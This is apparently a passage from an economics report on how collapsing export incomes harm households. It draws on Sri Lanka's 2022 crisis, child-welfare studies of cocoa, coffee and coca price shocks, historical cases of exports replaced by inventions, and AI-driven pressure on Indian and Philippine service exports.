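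| Sri Lanka | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods exports, billions of dollars | 11.9 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 13.1 |
| Goods imports, billions of dollars | 19.9 | 16.1 | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Usable reserves at year's end, billions of dollars | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Months of imports those reserves would cover | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Goods exports in 2021 were higher than before the pandemic, so the danger was not visible from exports alone. Reserves at the end of 2019 would have paid for only five months of imports on their own, but they lasted much longer because exports and other income still covered most of the import bill. The government did not stop paying its debts until April 2022.

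Meanwhile, the government damaged the harvest by banning imports of chemical fertilisers and pesticides from May to November 2021 in order to make all farming organic. It lifted the ban after months of protests by farmers, but by then the country had too little foreign currency to buy the chemicals. The *FAO/WFP Crop and Food Security Assessment Mission* (2022), a study by the two UN food agencies, forecast that the 2022 rice harvest would be 42 percent smaller than the year before. Tea, rubber and coconut production also fell, which reduced export earnings as well as farm incomes.

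The war in Ukraine made Sri Lanka's crisis worse in early 2022. In March the central bank devalued the rupee, and by July a dollar cost 360 rupees, up from 199 a year earlier. The government suspended payments on much of its foreign debt on 12 April and defaulted on its international bonds on 18 May. It limited imports of 350 goods, including dairy products, fruit and shoes, and later rationed fuel with a digital system. Shortages of food, fuel and cooking gas, along with daily power cuts, led to mass protests, and the president resigned.

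Food prices in July 2022 were 90.9 percent higher than a year before, so someone whose rupee wage had not changed could buy only 52 percent as much food. A family that received 100 dollars a month from abroad got 81 percent more rupees at the official rate, but could still buy about 5 percent less food than before. These families were much better protected than wage earners, but many migrants were sending less money.

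Rice farmers did not necessarily gain either. A farmer whose crop shrank by 42 percent needed a price 72 percent higher to take in the same number of rupees, and those rupees bought less than before.

FAO and WFP surveyed 2,970 households between 31 May and 17 June 2022 and estimated that 6.2 million people, 28 percent of the population, were moderately food insecure and 66,000 severely so. About a quarter of households were eating fewer meals a day, and nearly half were eating smaller portions. About one in four had taken steps that could harm them later, such as selling tools or other productive assets, cutting essential health care or taking children out of school. Food insecurity was highest on the tea estates.

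WFP's *Face-to-face Food Security Survey Brief* (2022) reported that 32 percent of people lacked secure access to food in September, and WFP's *Remote Household Food Security Survey Brief* (2022) reported 36 percent in October. Part of the increase may be due to the switch from in-person to remote interviews.

This hardship came partly from the lost tourism and remittances and partly from the government's choices to cut taxes, keep repaying bonds and impose the fertiliser ban. A more careful government would have entered 2022 with more dollars and a better harvest. Emergency loans from India and social transfers gave some relief.

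Sri Lanka's economy has since recovered much of its strength. The IMF (2026) reports growth of 5 percent in 2025, average inflation slightly below zero, and year-end reserves of 6.8 billion dollars, enough for 3.9 months of imports. In 2026 the country faced the aftermath of Cyclone Ditwah and the effects of war in the Middle East. It missed its end-of-June target for net reserves, which the government blamed mainly on the Middle East crisis (Daily FT, *Govt. says IMF review shows economy stable*, 2026). Growth and reserve figures do not show whether families who sold their tools or took children out of school have recovered.

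### How far a country resembles a person

A country short of dollars can draw on its savings while it waits for conditions to improve, as a labourer short of wages can, but the country has more ways to adjust.

A country can let its currency fall, which makes its exports cheaper for foreigners without renegotiating wages. In Sri Lanka, the gap between goods imports and exports shrank by about 3 billion dollars in 2022, but roughly four-fifths of the change came from importing less, partly because of import restrictions and shortages of foreign currency. A weaker currency would also do little to help a call centre if its customers could buy the same work from an AI system for less than the call centre's staff could live on.

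A country can also stop paying its debts. That frees dollars for imports, but it may frighten off lenders and the banks that finance trade. Months after Sri Lanka's default, at the end of 2022, the IMF still judged the country's usable reserves too small to cover essential imports such as fuel. Other governments and international lenders may help, but they can attach conditions and take too long, as happened with Bangladesh. Producing more at home takes at least a season and may require imported fertiliser and fuel. If the lost earnings never return, loans and reserves give a country time to adjust but do not replace the income.

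The most serious flaw in the comparison is that it does not show who goes hungry. A country with half its usual imports may feed everyone or leave some people with almost nothing. Ravallion notes that Cape Verde and Zimbabwe lost about 40 percent of their food output around the time of the 1983–84 famines in Ethiopia and Sudan, yet neither had a famine and their death rates fell.

A labourer without work, savings or benefits may starve even when her government has ample foreign reserves and pays every foreign creditor on time. More dollars in the central bank would feed her only if they led to a job, cheaper food or a payment she could spend.

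## What collapsing export incomes did to households

Economists have studied what families give up when export income falls by comparing households that depended on a failing export with similar households that did not. Most of the price falls they studied were temporary, and the results conflict. Cocoa farmers' children in Côte d'Ivoire lost schooling and grew less, while young children in Colombia's coffee districts became more likely to survive. The clearest cases of permanent loss, in which an invention abroad replaced the export, are much older, so historians have to reconstruct them from trade returns, censuses and official inquiries.

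### Cocoa in Côte d'Ivoire

A state marketing board set the price Ivorian farmers received for their cocoa. World prices had been falling since 1979 and the board's deficits were growing, so in June 1989 it cut the farmers' price for the first time in 25 years, from 400 to 250 CFA francs a kilogram. It cut the price again in 1990, to 200 francs.

Cogneau and Jedwab (2010), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Child Outcomes*, used national surveys from 1985–88 and 1993 that covered almost 50,000 children. The later survey did not follow the same families, so they compared how average outcomes changed in two groups, a method called difference-in-differences:

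*effect = (cocoa households in 1993 − cocoa households before) − (other farmers in 1993 − other farmers before)*

Consumption per person, including home-grown food, fell by 45 percent in cocoa households and by 33 percent among other farmers. Because the crisis hurt both groups, comparing them measures only the extra harm to cocoa families. When Cogneau and Jedwab compared families in the same district or village, who shared the same schools, clinics and labour market, the extra loss of consumption narrowed to between 8 and 10 percent. The lives of children in cocoa families still differed noticeably from those of other farmers' children.

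| Outcome in 1993 | Cocoa households relative to other farmers in the same district or village |
|---|---|
| Enrolled in school, ages 6–15 | 5 percentage points lower |
| Worked in the past week, ages 12–15 | 9 to 12 percentage points higher |
| Height for age, ages 2–4 | 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations lower |
| Recently ill or injured, ages 6–15 | about 4 percentage points higher |

For a three-year-old, the difference in height is one to two centimetres. Girls under 12 lost the most schooling, perhaps because their parents enrolled them later. Among 12- to 15-year-olds, it was boys who left school and went to work, but the surveys did not count household chores, so they may have missed extra work by girls. Cogneau and Jedwab found no sign that cocoa families had fewer surviving infants than their neighbours.

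School enrolment fell by roughly half a percentage point for each additional 1 percent of consumption lost. The economist Robert Jensen, whose work Cogneau and Jedwab discuss, had found a similar rate in the same country after poor rains in 1986–87, when incomes fell by about 30 percent and enrolment by 20 percentage points. The similar results make the estimate more credible, but two shocks in one country are too few to establish a general rule.

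Farmers expected the slump to end. A cocoa tree takes five years to bear and can live for decades, so few gave up the crop, and many went on planting. The price did begin to recover in 1994. A family with savings or access to credit could have kept its children in school until then. Cogneau and Jedwab conclude that most families could not borrow enough, and a child who missed those years of food or schooling may never have caught up.

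### Coffee in Colombia

Miller and Urdinola (2010), in *Cyclicality, Mortality, and the Value of Time*, found the opposite pattern. Fewer young children died in Colombia's coffee-growing areas when world coffee prices fell, and more died when prices rose. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Lucrative but Deadly*, the study used three sudden price changes that began outside Colombia: increases after a 1975 frost and a 1985 drought in Brazil, and a drop after the International Coffee Agreement collapsed in 1989–90.

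Colombia's death registers were badly incomplete, so Miller and Urdinola inferred deaths from how many people born in each place and year were counted in later censuses. *Is Mortality in Developing Countries Procyclical?*, their early draft from 2006, estimated that when coffee prices changed by about a quarter of their long-run average, child deaths changed by 15 percent in a county with a typical amount of coffee. That figure is preliminary and at best a rough guide. The direction of the effect is more certain because it is also the main result of the published article.

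Their explanation is that coffee prices changed how parents spent their time. Most Colombian coffee grew on farms of seven hectares or less, where the owners did much of the weeding and pruning themselves. When prices were high, an extra day of this work earned more, so parents spent less time fetching clean water, breastfeeding and taking children to be vaccinated. Public clinics charged little or nothing before 1993, but a visit could mean crossing a mountain and waiting for days. When prices fell, parents gave up less income by taking time off to go, and more children received vaccinations and more pregnant women had check-ups.

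Growers' incomes also swung less than the world price because their national federation paid them more than the market would have in bad years and less in good ones. The Ivorian board, by contrast, halved what it paid.

A later coffee slump was much more harmful. Between 1998 and 2003 the world price fell by 73 percent as Brazil and Vietnam grew more coffee, and Dube and Vargas found in *Resource Curse in Reverse* that the fall made civil war violence more frequent and more intense in Colombia's coffee regions. The earlier coffee result also applies only to children. *The public health impact of economic fluctuations in a Latin American country*, which covers 1980 to 2010, found no evidence that adult deaths in Colombia rose in good economic years.

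### Why the results point in different directions

A child's health depends on what the family can buy, such as food and medicine, and on how much time someone has to look after the child. For a small change,

*change in health ≈ a × change in goods + b × change in care time*

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that describe how much each one helps. A fall in export income reduces the goods. Its effect on care time could go either way: parents may work less because work pays worse, or more because they need the money. Miller and Urdinola's result requires care time to rise, and to matter more than the lost goods.

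The best test comes from Peru, where both responses occurred in the same slump. In 1995 the Peruvian and Colombian air forces, with American support, began shooting down aircraft suspected of carrying coca to Colombia. The price of coca leaves in Peru fell by half within a year and stayed low until 1999. Coca had provided about half of household income in the main growing areas.

In *Commodity Price Shocks and Child Mortality*, Martinez Carrasco and Romero (2022) used the 2007 census to count the surviving people born in each district and year, then compared the 193 districts that grew coca with the rest of the country. In the average coca district, the group born as the price fell was about half a percent smaller than expected, equivalent to a 6 to 11 percent rise in deaths before age five. Couples choosing to have fewer children could not easily explain the gap, because most of these babies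 were conceived before the price fell.

In poor districts, mothers took on more paid work, families spent less on food and health, and women had fewer check-ups during pregnancy. In better-off districts, mothers worked less, as in Colombia, and child deaths did not rise. Parents who lose work can spend the time caring for their children only if the family has enough to live on in the meantime. The farm labourer in the earlier example would have to look for more work. A dismissed call-centre clerk might also have more time for her children, but whether they benefit would depend on her savings, any other household income, and whether the local clinic is free.

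Evidence from many countries suggests that the Colombian pattern is unusual. In *Sweet Child of Mine*, Berman, Rotunno and Ziparo (2025) linked surveys from 54 developing countries to world prices for the crops that suit each area. In their working paper, which covers about a million children under five, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in crop prices during pregnancy improved the child's later health by 0.19 standard deviations. When crop prices were high during pregnancy, mothers spent more time at home and less at work outside it, the opposite of what Miller and Urdinola's argument would predict.

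Parents also seem to favour children born in better times. Those children were more likely to be breastfed and fully vaccinated, while a younger sibling received somewhat less. If parents do favour them, a slump can widen differences within a family that a survey of household income would not detect.

### National income and infant deaths

When a country's exports collapse, the losses usually spread beyond exporters, because other businesses lose customers and the government loses tax revenue. Baird, Friedman and Schady (2009), in *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World*, tried to capture the whole effect with records of 1.7 million births in 59 developing countries. They tested whether more infants died in years when GDP per person was below its trend. On average, a 1 percent fall in GDP per person was associated with 0.24 to 0.40 more infant deaths per 1,000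 births, and the increase was larger for girls than for boys.

If the relationship were proportional, a 10 percent fall would mean 240 to 400 more deaths per 100,000 babies. Large recessions may cause more deaths than that. *Infant mortality over the business cycle in the developing world* (Baird, Friedman and Schady, 2007), an earlier version of the paper, found the link especially strong when GDP fell sharply, and estimated that such contractions might have caused more than a million extra deaths since 1980.

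One of the three, Norbert Schady, later qualified the result in *Aggregate Economic Shocks and Infant Mortality* (Schady and Smitz 2012), which examined mainly middle-income countries one at a time. In most of them, infant deaths either fell in recessions or did not change. The paper found a consistent link only when GDP fell by 15 percent or more. This fits the evidence from Peru, since better-off families and health services can get through an ordinary recession but may not cope with a very deep one. An average across 59 countries is therefore a poor forecast for any one of them.

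A fall in GDP can also have many causes. Some, such as drought or war, can kill children directly, and a government short of money may close clinics. The crop-price studies isolate the effect of lost income better, but they cover fewer places and usually leave out the damage to public services. A large AI shock to a country's exports could reduce household incomes and damage public services, so neither set of studies is a complete guide to its effects.

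More recent work looks at malnutrition as well as deaths. Headey and Ruel (2022), in *Economic shocks predict increases in child wasting prevalence*, used surveys of 1.26 million children in 52 countries between 1990 and 2018 to study wasting, or dangerously low weight for height. They estimated that a 10 percent fall in national income raises moderate and severe wasting by 14 to 18 percent the following year. In a country where 10 percent of children were wasted, the share would rise to between 11.4 and 11.8 percent. They estimated a larger increase, of 22 to 29 percent, for severe wasting, the most dangerous kind.

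There was some evidence that urban children were more sensitive to falling incomes than rural ones, which is worrying for a shock that begins in office work. Children's diets also became less varied when incomes fell, although this result was statistically clear for only one of Headey and Ruel's two measures of national income.

When the pandemic hit, researchers used these historical relationships to make forecasts. A study described in BMJ's *Likely extra 267,000 infant deaths in 2020 prompted by COVID-19 economic downturn* (2021) combined records of 5.2 million births with economic projections for 128 countries. It estimated 267,208 more infant deaths than expected in 2020, an increase of nearly 7 percent, with a plausible range of 112,000 to 422,000. Headey and Ruel predicted 9.4 million more children with wasting. Both figures are projected from past recessions rather than counted. Headey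 and Ruel consider theirs a likely upper limit because many governments provided emergency support in 2020 that families had not received in earlier recessions.

### Exports that an invention replaced

Coffee and cocoa prices fall and rise again. Christopher Ruhm, an economist who found that health also improves in recessions in rich countries, warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review article that a permanent change in the coffee price might affect health quite differently from a temporary one. He expected a lasting rise in income to improve health by making life more secure. By the same reasoning, a lasting fall could harm children even where a brief slump did not.

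If AI makes a kind of office work much cheaper, its old price is unlikely to return. Three historical exports met a similar fate.

| Export | What replaced it abroad | Importance before | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian handloom cloth | British machine-made yarn and cloth | About a third of India's exports in 1811 | Under 4 percent of exports by 1850 |
| Indian indigo | Synthetic indigo, on sale from 1897 | Around 4 or 5 percent of India's exports in the mid-1890s | Area planted down by more than four-fifths by 1914 |
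| Chilean nitrate | Synthetic ammonia, made on an industrial scale from 1913 | About three-quarters of Chile's exports before the First World War | Tonnage exported down by about nine-tenths between 1929 and 1932 |

### Indian cloth and the dispute over deindustrialisation

Indian weavers lost their foreign customers first and then much of their home market. Britain sold India about a million yards of cotton cloth in 1814 and close to a billion in 1870, and by about 1880 imports supplied more than half of the cloth Indians used. Machines were one cause and tariffs were another, since Britain had charged heavy duties on Indian cloth while its own goods entered India at low rates. The economic historians David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argue that the decline began earlier, when the break-up of the Mughal Empire and droughts made food, and therefore labour, more expensive.

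Historians still disagree about how many people lost their livelihoods. Amiya Bagchi compared a survey of part of Bihar from about 1810 with the 1901 census and concluded that the share of people who depended on industry had fallen from 18.6 to 8.5 percent. Marika Vicziany objected that the early survey was too unreliable to compare with the census. Morris David Morris suggested that a growing market and cheap imported yarn could have kept the number of weavers steady. Tirthankar Roy has shown that handloom output grew in the early twentieth century, as weavers used machine-made yarn for saris and other cloth that mills did not make well.

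The disagreement narrows considerably when spinners and weavers are considered separately. Women did most hand spinning, often at home between other tasks, and machines eliminated most of this work. Weavers could buy the machine-made yarn, so many kept working, though often for lower earnings. Counts of full-time craftsmen leave out much of the income that women lost, which had helped buy grain when farm work was scarce.

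The colonial government relied mainly on land taxes, so the decline of weaving did not ruin its finances. India's exports shifted towards raw cotton, opium, indigo and other farm products. Modern cotton mills opened in Bombay from the 1850s and employed roughly a quarter of a million people by 1914. The mills revived the industry, but decades after the first losses and in different cities. They rarely hired the village women who had lost their spinning work.

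### Indigo

The German chemical company BASF took many years to develop a profitable synthetic indigo. Once it succeeded, the indigo plantations declined within two decades. The First World War cut off German dye and briefly revived them, but they shrank again when the war ended.

Many indigo growers did not regret losing the crop. In Champaran, a district of Bihar, European planters obliged their tenants to grow indigo on three-twentieths of their land and paid them poorly for it. When the market collapsed, some planters passed their losses on to tenants by charging them higher rents or a large lump sum to be released from the obligation. Mohandas Gandhi took up the tenants' case in 1917, and a law of 1918 abolished the obligation and reduced some of the rents.

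The land could grow rice, sugar cane or tobacco instead of indigo, which had been a small part of India's exports, so neither the balance of payments nor government revenue was in serious danger. The seasonal labourers in the indigo factories had no land to switch to another crop. Their lost wages are much harder to trace than the planters' complaints or the tenants' rents.

### Chilean nitrate

Chile depended on nitrate, a mineral used in fertiliser and explosives, more than India ever depended on indigo. Before the First World War, taxes on nitrate exports supplied around half of the government's revenue. By then, German chemists had learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and BASF opened the first large plant in 1913.

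Chile's share of the world's nitrogen supply fell from more than half before the First World War to about a quarter by the end of the 1920s. The danger was easy to underestimate because world demand grew so fast that Chile still exported about as much nitrate in 1928 as it had before the war. When demand collapsed in the Great Depression, the number of nitrate workers fell from about 60,000 to under 10,000 in roughly four years. Families left the desert camps for the south, and many ended up in crowded shelters in Santiago, where typhus spread.

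The government had given up its export tax in 1930–31 in exchange for a share in a new nitrate company, which soon failed. It had also borrowed heavily abroad in the late 1920s. In July 1931 it stopped paying its foreign debt, and President Carlos Ibáñez resigned. The Depression had also cut the price of copper, so nobody can say exactly how much of the collapse was due to synthetic nitrogen. Copper exports recovered with the world economy, but nitrate never regained its old importance.

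Copper became Chile's main export, and new factories opened under the protection of tariffs. The large copper mines, mostly American-owned, eventually provided new tax revenue, but they employed fewer workers than the nitrate fields had at their peak. A country's export income can therefore recover without bringing back all the lost jobs.

### Bridging a loss or replacing it

A little arithmetic shows why it matters whether a loss ends. Suppose a household loses an amount *L* each year for *n* years, and can save and borrow at an interest rate *r*. If it spreads the loss evenly over all future years, it has to reduce its spending by

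*yearly cut = L × [1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ]*

With interest at 5 percent, a household that can borrow to spread out a one-year loss must cut its annual spending by about 5 percent of *L*, the income it loses each year. The cut rises to 22 percent if the loss lasts five years and 39 percent if it lasts ten. If the loss is permanent, the household must cut its spending by all of *L*, however good its credit, unless it finds new earnings or receives a lasting transfer.

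Poor households can seldom borrow on the easy terms this formula assumes. The cocoa farmers' loss was temporary, but they still had to absorb much of it at once. Kebede, who studied coffee growers in Ethiopia, leaves open whether villagers can protect one another against a shock that hits them all. A temporary loss may therefore do about as much damage in the first year as a permanent one. The difference grows afterwards, as households with a permanent loss run out of things to sell.

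People also have to decide what to do before they know whether a loss is temporary or permanent. The Ivorian farmers who kept planting cocoa made the right choice. An indigo planter who kept planting after 1897 would have lost his investment, despite a few good years during the First World War. Chile's foreign loans would have made sense if nitrate exports had recovered, but they did not, and the government ended up with more debt and less income.

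A collapse caused by AI may also start faster than the earlier ones did. British manufacturers took decades to build enough mills to supply India, and Chile's nitrate industry stayed large for about fifteen years after the first ammonia plant opened. Workers and governments had time to notice the change, though many did little in response. A firm that already uses AI agents for some of its work could end a foreign contract at its next renewal, and laid-off staff would need other earnings within months.

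## AI and the export of services

India and the Philippines export a lot of office work of the kind AI agents can now do. Both countries' industries were still growing in their latest full year, but clients have begun to demand much lower prices, and some of the largest employers have almost stopped expanding. The industries may be adapting, or existing contracts may only be delaying a decline.

### Price, volume and the share kept at home

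What a country earns from a service it exports is the product of three numbers:

*earnings = price per unit × units sold × share kept at home*

A unit might be a customer query or an hour of programming. The share kept at home is the part of the client's payment that goes on local wages, rent, taxes and profits. The rest goes to foreign owners and suppliers, including the AI companies whose software the exporter uses. Jobs also depend on volume, but in a different way:

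*jobs = units sold ÷ units per worker*

AI tends to lower the price of exported services and raise the amount of work each worker can handle. The effect on exporting countries then depends mostly on how much clients buy. This table uses invented figures for a group of call centres that answers 10 million queries a year.

| | Before AI | Cheaper service brings new demand | Revenue grows, hiring stalls | Clients take the work back |
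|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per query | $2.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Queries a year | 10 million | 18 million | 15 million | 6 million |
| Clients pay | $20 million | $27 million | $22.5 million | $9 million |
| Share kept at home | 80% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Earnings kept at home | $16 million | $20.3 million | $16.9 million | $6.8 million |
| Queries per worker | 10,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
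| Workers | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 400 |

If the lower price persuades clients to send 80 percent more queries, the country earns 27 percent more and the call centres hire 200 people. If clients send 50 percent more, revenue rises by an eighth, but the call centres need no new staff. If clients install their own AI systems and send abroad only the queries those systems cannot handle, earnings fall by 58 percent and 600 people lose their jobs.

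In this example, the country needs 42 percent more queries to keep its earnings level and 50 percent more to keep all the jobs. If the increase falls between those two figures, the country earns more dollars with fewer workers. The central bank would see nothing wrong, because the country could import slightly more than before, but some former call-centre workers could no longer buy what they need.

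### The work that agents can do

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR's more recent figure is about a working week, but it is for tasks that models complete only half the time. The improvement is therefore smaller than a direct comparison of the two figures suggests, though agents can clearly do much more than they could at the start of the year.

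An agent that succeeds half the time is already useful if someone can easily check its work. A programmer can test a piece of code and discard it if it fails, but a bank cannot do the same with replies to its customers, who may lose money before anyone notices a mistake. Agents are therefore most useful to clients for routine programming, software maintenance, translation, proofreading, data entry and standard customer questions. People still do most of the work of settling unusual complaints, finding out what a client actually needs and fitting new software to old systems, and they take responsibility when something goes wrong.

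Many export jobs combine routine and more difficult tasks. A call-centre worker may spend most of the day resetting passwords and a small part of it helping customers whose accounts have been emptied by thieves. Automating password resets does not eliminate the job, but the company may need fewer people to do the remaining work.

### India's exports and its largest companies

Nasscom, the industry's association, reports that India's technology exports grew by 13 percent in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, from $233.3 billion to $264.4 billion. The central bank, which counts only software services, recorded a similar rise, from $180.6 billion to $203.7 billion, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026).

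The ten largest listed IT companies contributed little to this growth. Their combined sales rose by 3.6 percent in dollars, to $93.3 billion. If all those sales counted as software exports, other companies' exports would have grown by about 22 percent. Much of the difference may come from *global capability centres*, offices that multinationals set up in India to do their own software and back-office work. When a foreign bank moves a project from an Indian contractor to its own office in Bangalore, the contractor loses revenue but the work stays in India.

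This shift began more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ten companies' sales peaked at 71.9 percent of India's software exports in fiscal 2018 and had fallen to 45.8 percent by fiscal 2026. Their slow growth is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that India is losing work to AI.

The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized IT services company, told Reuters that clients want the same work for 25 to 30 percent less (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*, 2026). At those prices, a company has to do 33 to 43 percent more work to earn the same revenue. The investment bank Nomura estimates that AI now saves clients 25 to 40 percent, compared with the 15 to 25 percent discounts that companies used to give when contracts were renewed. Prices have fallen most for developing and maintaining applications and for running clients'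 computer infrastructure.

Nomura nevertheless expects these cuts to reduce the sector's revenue by only 3 to 4 percent in fiscal 2027, according to Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). The total can be much smaller than the individual cuts partly because companies do not renegotiate all their contracts at once. A 30 percent cut on an eighth of a company's business lowers its revenue by just under 4 percent.

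Clients are also increasingly paying for results. Indian companies traditionally billed by the hour, so a client with a bigger project paid for more people. The chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) says payment now depends on results in about 80 percent of contracts in the division that handles finance, human resources and similar work. Two people familiar with a contract between HCLTech and the German utility E.ON told Reuters that HCLTech receives nothing in the first year and that later payments depend on efficiency gains.

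A contract of this kind lets the exporter profit if AI saves more labour than the exporter promised, but makes it pay for the extra staff if AI saves less. Some companies may be promising too much. The chief executive of Tech Mahindra told analysts that rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices on that basis.

TCS cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025. Ishwarbharath and colleagues note that, as of August 2026, it was the only Indian IT company to have announced mass layoffs since the AI boom began. At most of the others, the change is in recruitment. Large companies used to hire many engineering graduates, give them simple coding to do and promote a few of them to run projects. V. Balakrishnan, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, told Reuters that this staffing pyramid "is gone" because coding agents can do the simple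 work. Layoff counts leave out graduates who never get an offer, and whose families may have borrowed to pay for their degrees.

Smaller companies have gained from the same changes. In the April to June quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 16 percent at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, both mid-sized companies, but by 1 to 3 percent at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. A large workforce helped the big companies win contracts when every project needed hundreds of programmers, but it is less of an advantage when a small team with AI agents can do the same job.

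### The Philippines and the lowered target

The Philippine industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and took in $40 billion, or about $21,000 per worker. Its contact centres and similar services added roughly 60,000 workers, reaching 1.68 million. J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, gives these figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), and warns that they do not isolate the effect of AI. Companies can cut some jobs while adding others, and they might have hired more people without AI.

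The industry had planned to employ 2.5 million people by 2028. Its best case is now 2.14 million, 360,000 fewer. Reaching the old target from 1.9 million would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year, while the new one requires about 4 percent. Employment grew by 3.7 percent in 2025. Punongbayan concludes that the old target was partly too ambitious, and the growth rates support this. Still, the industry is now planning for growth that would have looked disappointing a few years ago, and many young people in the country hope to work in it.

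The Philippines keeps only part of what clients pay, because foreign companies own most of its contact centres and send profits abroad. According to a World Bank case study described in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025), more of the value would leave the country if the industry relied on AI developed or hosted elsewhere. For example, a contact centre that replaces a third of its staff with foreign software may sell the same volume of work at the same price while a smaller share of the revenue stays in the country.

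By late 2025 about two-thirds of the country's digital service exporters were introducing AI, but only a quarter had seen a change in the kinds of jobs they had. AI may have mainly assisted workers until then. Companies may also need time to reorganise after they buy a new tool, in which case jobs would change later.

### Evidence on cause and effect

To measure AI's effect on industry totals, researchers have to estimate what those totals would have been without it. Their results differ, partly because their studies measure different things.

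In the best-known study of call-centre work, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided what to send. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, as *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, also notes.

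If a company's staff become 15 percent more productive and the number of customer issues stays the same, it needs 13 percent fewer staff. If cheaper service brings in 15 percent more issues, it needs all its current staff. The experiment cannot show which happens, because it measured how agents handled the calls they had, not how many calls clients sent abroad. It also tested an AI system that assists human agents, and one that answers customers without a human agent could have a very different effect on jobs.

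Paulo Bastos and Gaurav Nayyar looked for an effect on trade itself in *Artificial Intelligence and International Trade in Services: Evidence from the United States* (2026), a background paper for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). American companies buy a large share of the world's offshore office work, so signs that AI is replacing that work could show up in their trade. The World Bank report cites the paper as an example of research that finds no measurable effect of AI on offshoring. This is evidence against a large and general collapse so far, but it would also be consistent with AI helping some exporters and hurting others by similar amounts.

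Job advertisements in South Asia do show an effect. In a box in the same report, the World Bank used data on 196,202 firms to compare postings before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Postings for work three-quarters of the way up the ranking of AI exposure fell by 1.6 percent relative to postings for work a quarter of the way up. Because this is a relative change, total hiring could have risen over the same period.

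The effect was larger among the South Asian branches of foreign multinationals, and smaller among local firms with no foreign customers. The Bank suggests that multinationals can move automated tasks across borders more easily, although local firms may just have been slower to adopt AI. Multinationals' Indian offices have grown rapidly overall, but they could still be hiring fewer people for the tasks AI does best. The Bank also estimates that monthly job listings fell by about 20 percent for the most exposed white-collar occupations, where AI can readily replace the worker.

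The largest losses appear among freelancers. In *Automation without Borders*, Betai and Chen (2026) studied a global platform where 91 percent of transactions cross a border. They asked an AI model to rate how well AI could perform each of more than 2,700 skills, averaging 100 ratings per skill. They then compared how demand for higher-rated and lower-rated skills changed between January 2022 and December 2024. For a skill with an average rating, contracts with workers in developing countries fell by 34 percent, but they found no such effect in developed countries.

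Betai and Chen give two figures for the fall in the value of this work, 43 percent and 53 percent, and only the lower one is consistent with their estimate for contracts. Freelancers who stayed on the platform won 37 percent fewer jobs, but each job paid 41 percent more on average, so their total earnings did not change by a statistically significant amount. The top 1 percent of workers took a much larger share of the jobs and earnings. Clients seem to have used AI for simple tasks and kept hiring people for difficult ones, which helps established freelancers but hurts beginners.

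These estimates may overstate the total loss. If a client who no longer needs a translator spends the money on a video editor instead, demand falls for one skill and rises for the other, and both changes widen the measured gap. But earlier research found a shift in the same direction on another leading platform, where advertisements for easily automated writing and coding work fell by 21 percent relative to those for manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

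Freelancers also have almost no protection against being replaced by AI. A client can stop posting jobs the day it finds that an AI system does them well enough, whereas a company with a five-year contract for 2,000 staff has to negotiate. A decline in work on freelance platforms may therefore be an early sign of what will happen to large contracts, though the decline there may be smaller because a whole department is harder to automate than small, separate tasks.

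AI could make foreign workers more attractive to employers by improving their work and making it easier to coordinate with colleagues elsewhere. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) tested this with companies that adopted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Among 4,509 companies that already had staff in India, technical hiring there fell by an estimated 6 percent after four quarters, compared with 3 percent in the companies' home countries. But the margin of error for India runs from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 36 percent, so the result neither supports nor rules out a shift towards India.

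### Weak demand and American restrictions

Nomura also blames clients' lower spending on high energy prices, an uncertain world economy and weak demand for projects that clients can easily postpone. Large contracts have kept up the total value of deals at the leading Indian companies, but weak spending and AI-driven price cuts are reducing the number of small projects, according to Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026).

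The trade site Outsource Accelerator reports that three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that US hiring in occupations more exposed to AI had begun to diverge from hiring in less exposed ones before 2022, and that the trend did not clearly change when ChatGPT came out. A researcher whose data start in late 2022 could therefore mistake an older slowdown for an effect of AI.

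American politicians are also trying to bring call centres back to the United States. As introduced in the Senate in 2025, the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill would have barred companies that move call centres abroad from some federal grants and loans, and let callers ask for an agent in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, has made its own proposals to bring call centres back. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times that clients may put off expanding in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. About three-quarters of the Philippine contact-centre industry's clients are in the United States, so even a modest change in their plans could slow hiring.

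The three causes should have different effects. Weak demand reduces spending on work whether or not AI can do it. American restrictions affect work for American clients, including complicated calls that no AI system can handle, but should have little effect on work for European and Asian clients. If AI is the main cause, the losses should be concentrated in the tasks most exposed to AI, whatever the client's nationality. A task-by-task comparison of Philippine call centres that serve Americans with those that serve Europeans would help to distinguish the three causes.

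Automation and restrictions on offshoring can also reinforce each other. If a US rule makes Filipino staff more expensive, an American company may buy an AI system rather than hire Americans, who cost more. It then has no reason to hire in the Philippines again if Congress later repeals the rule.

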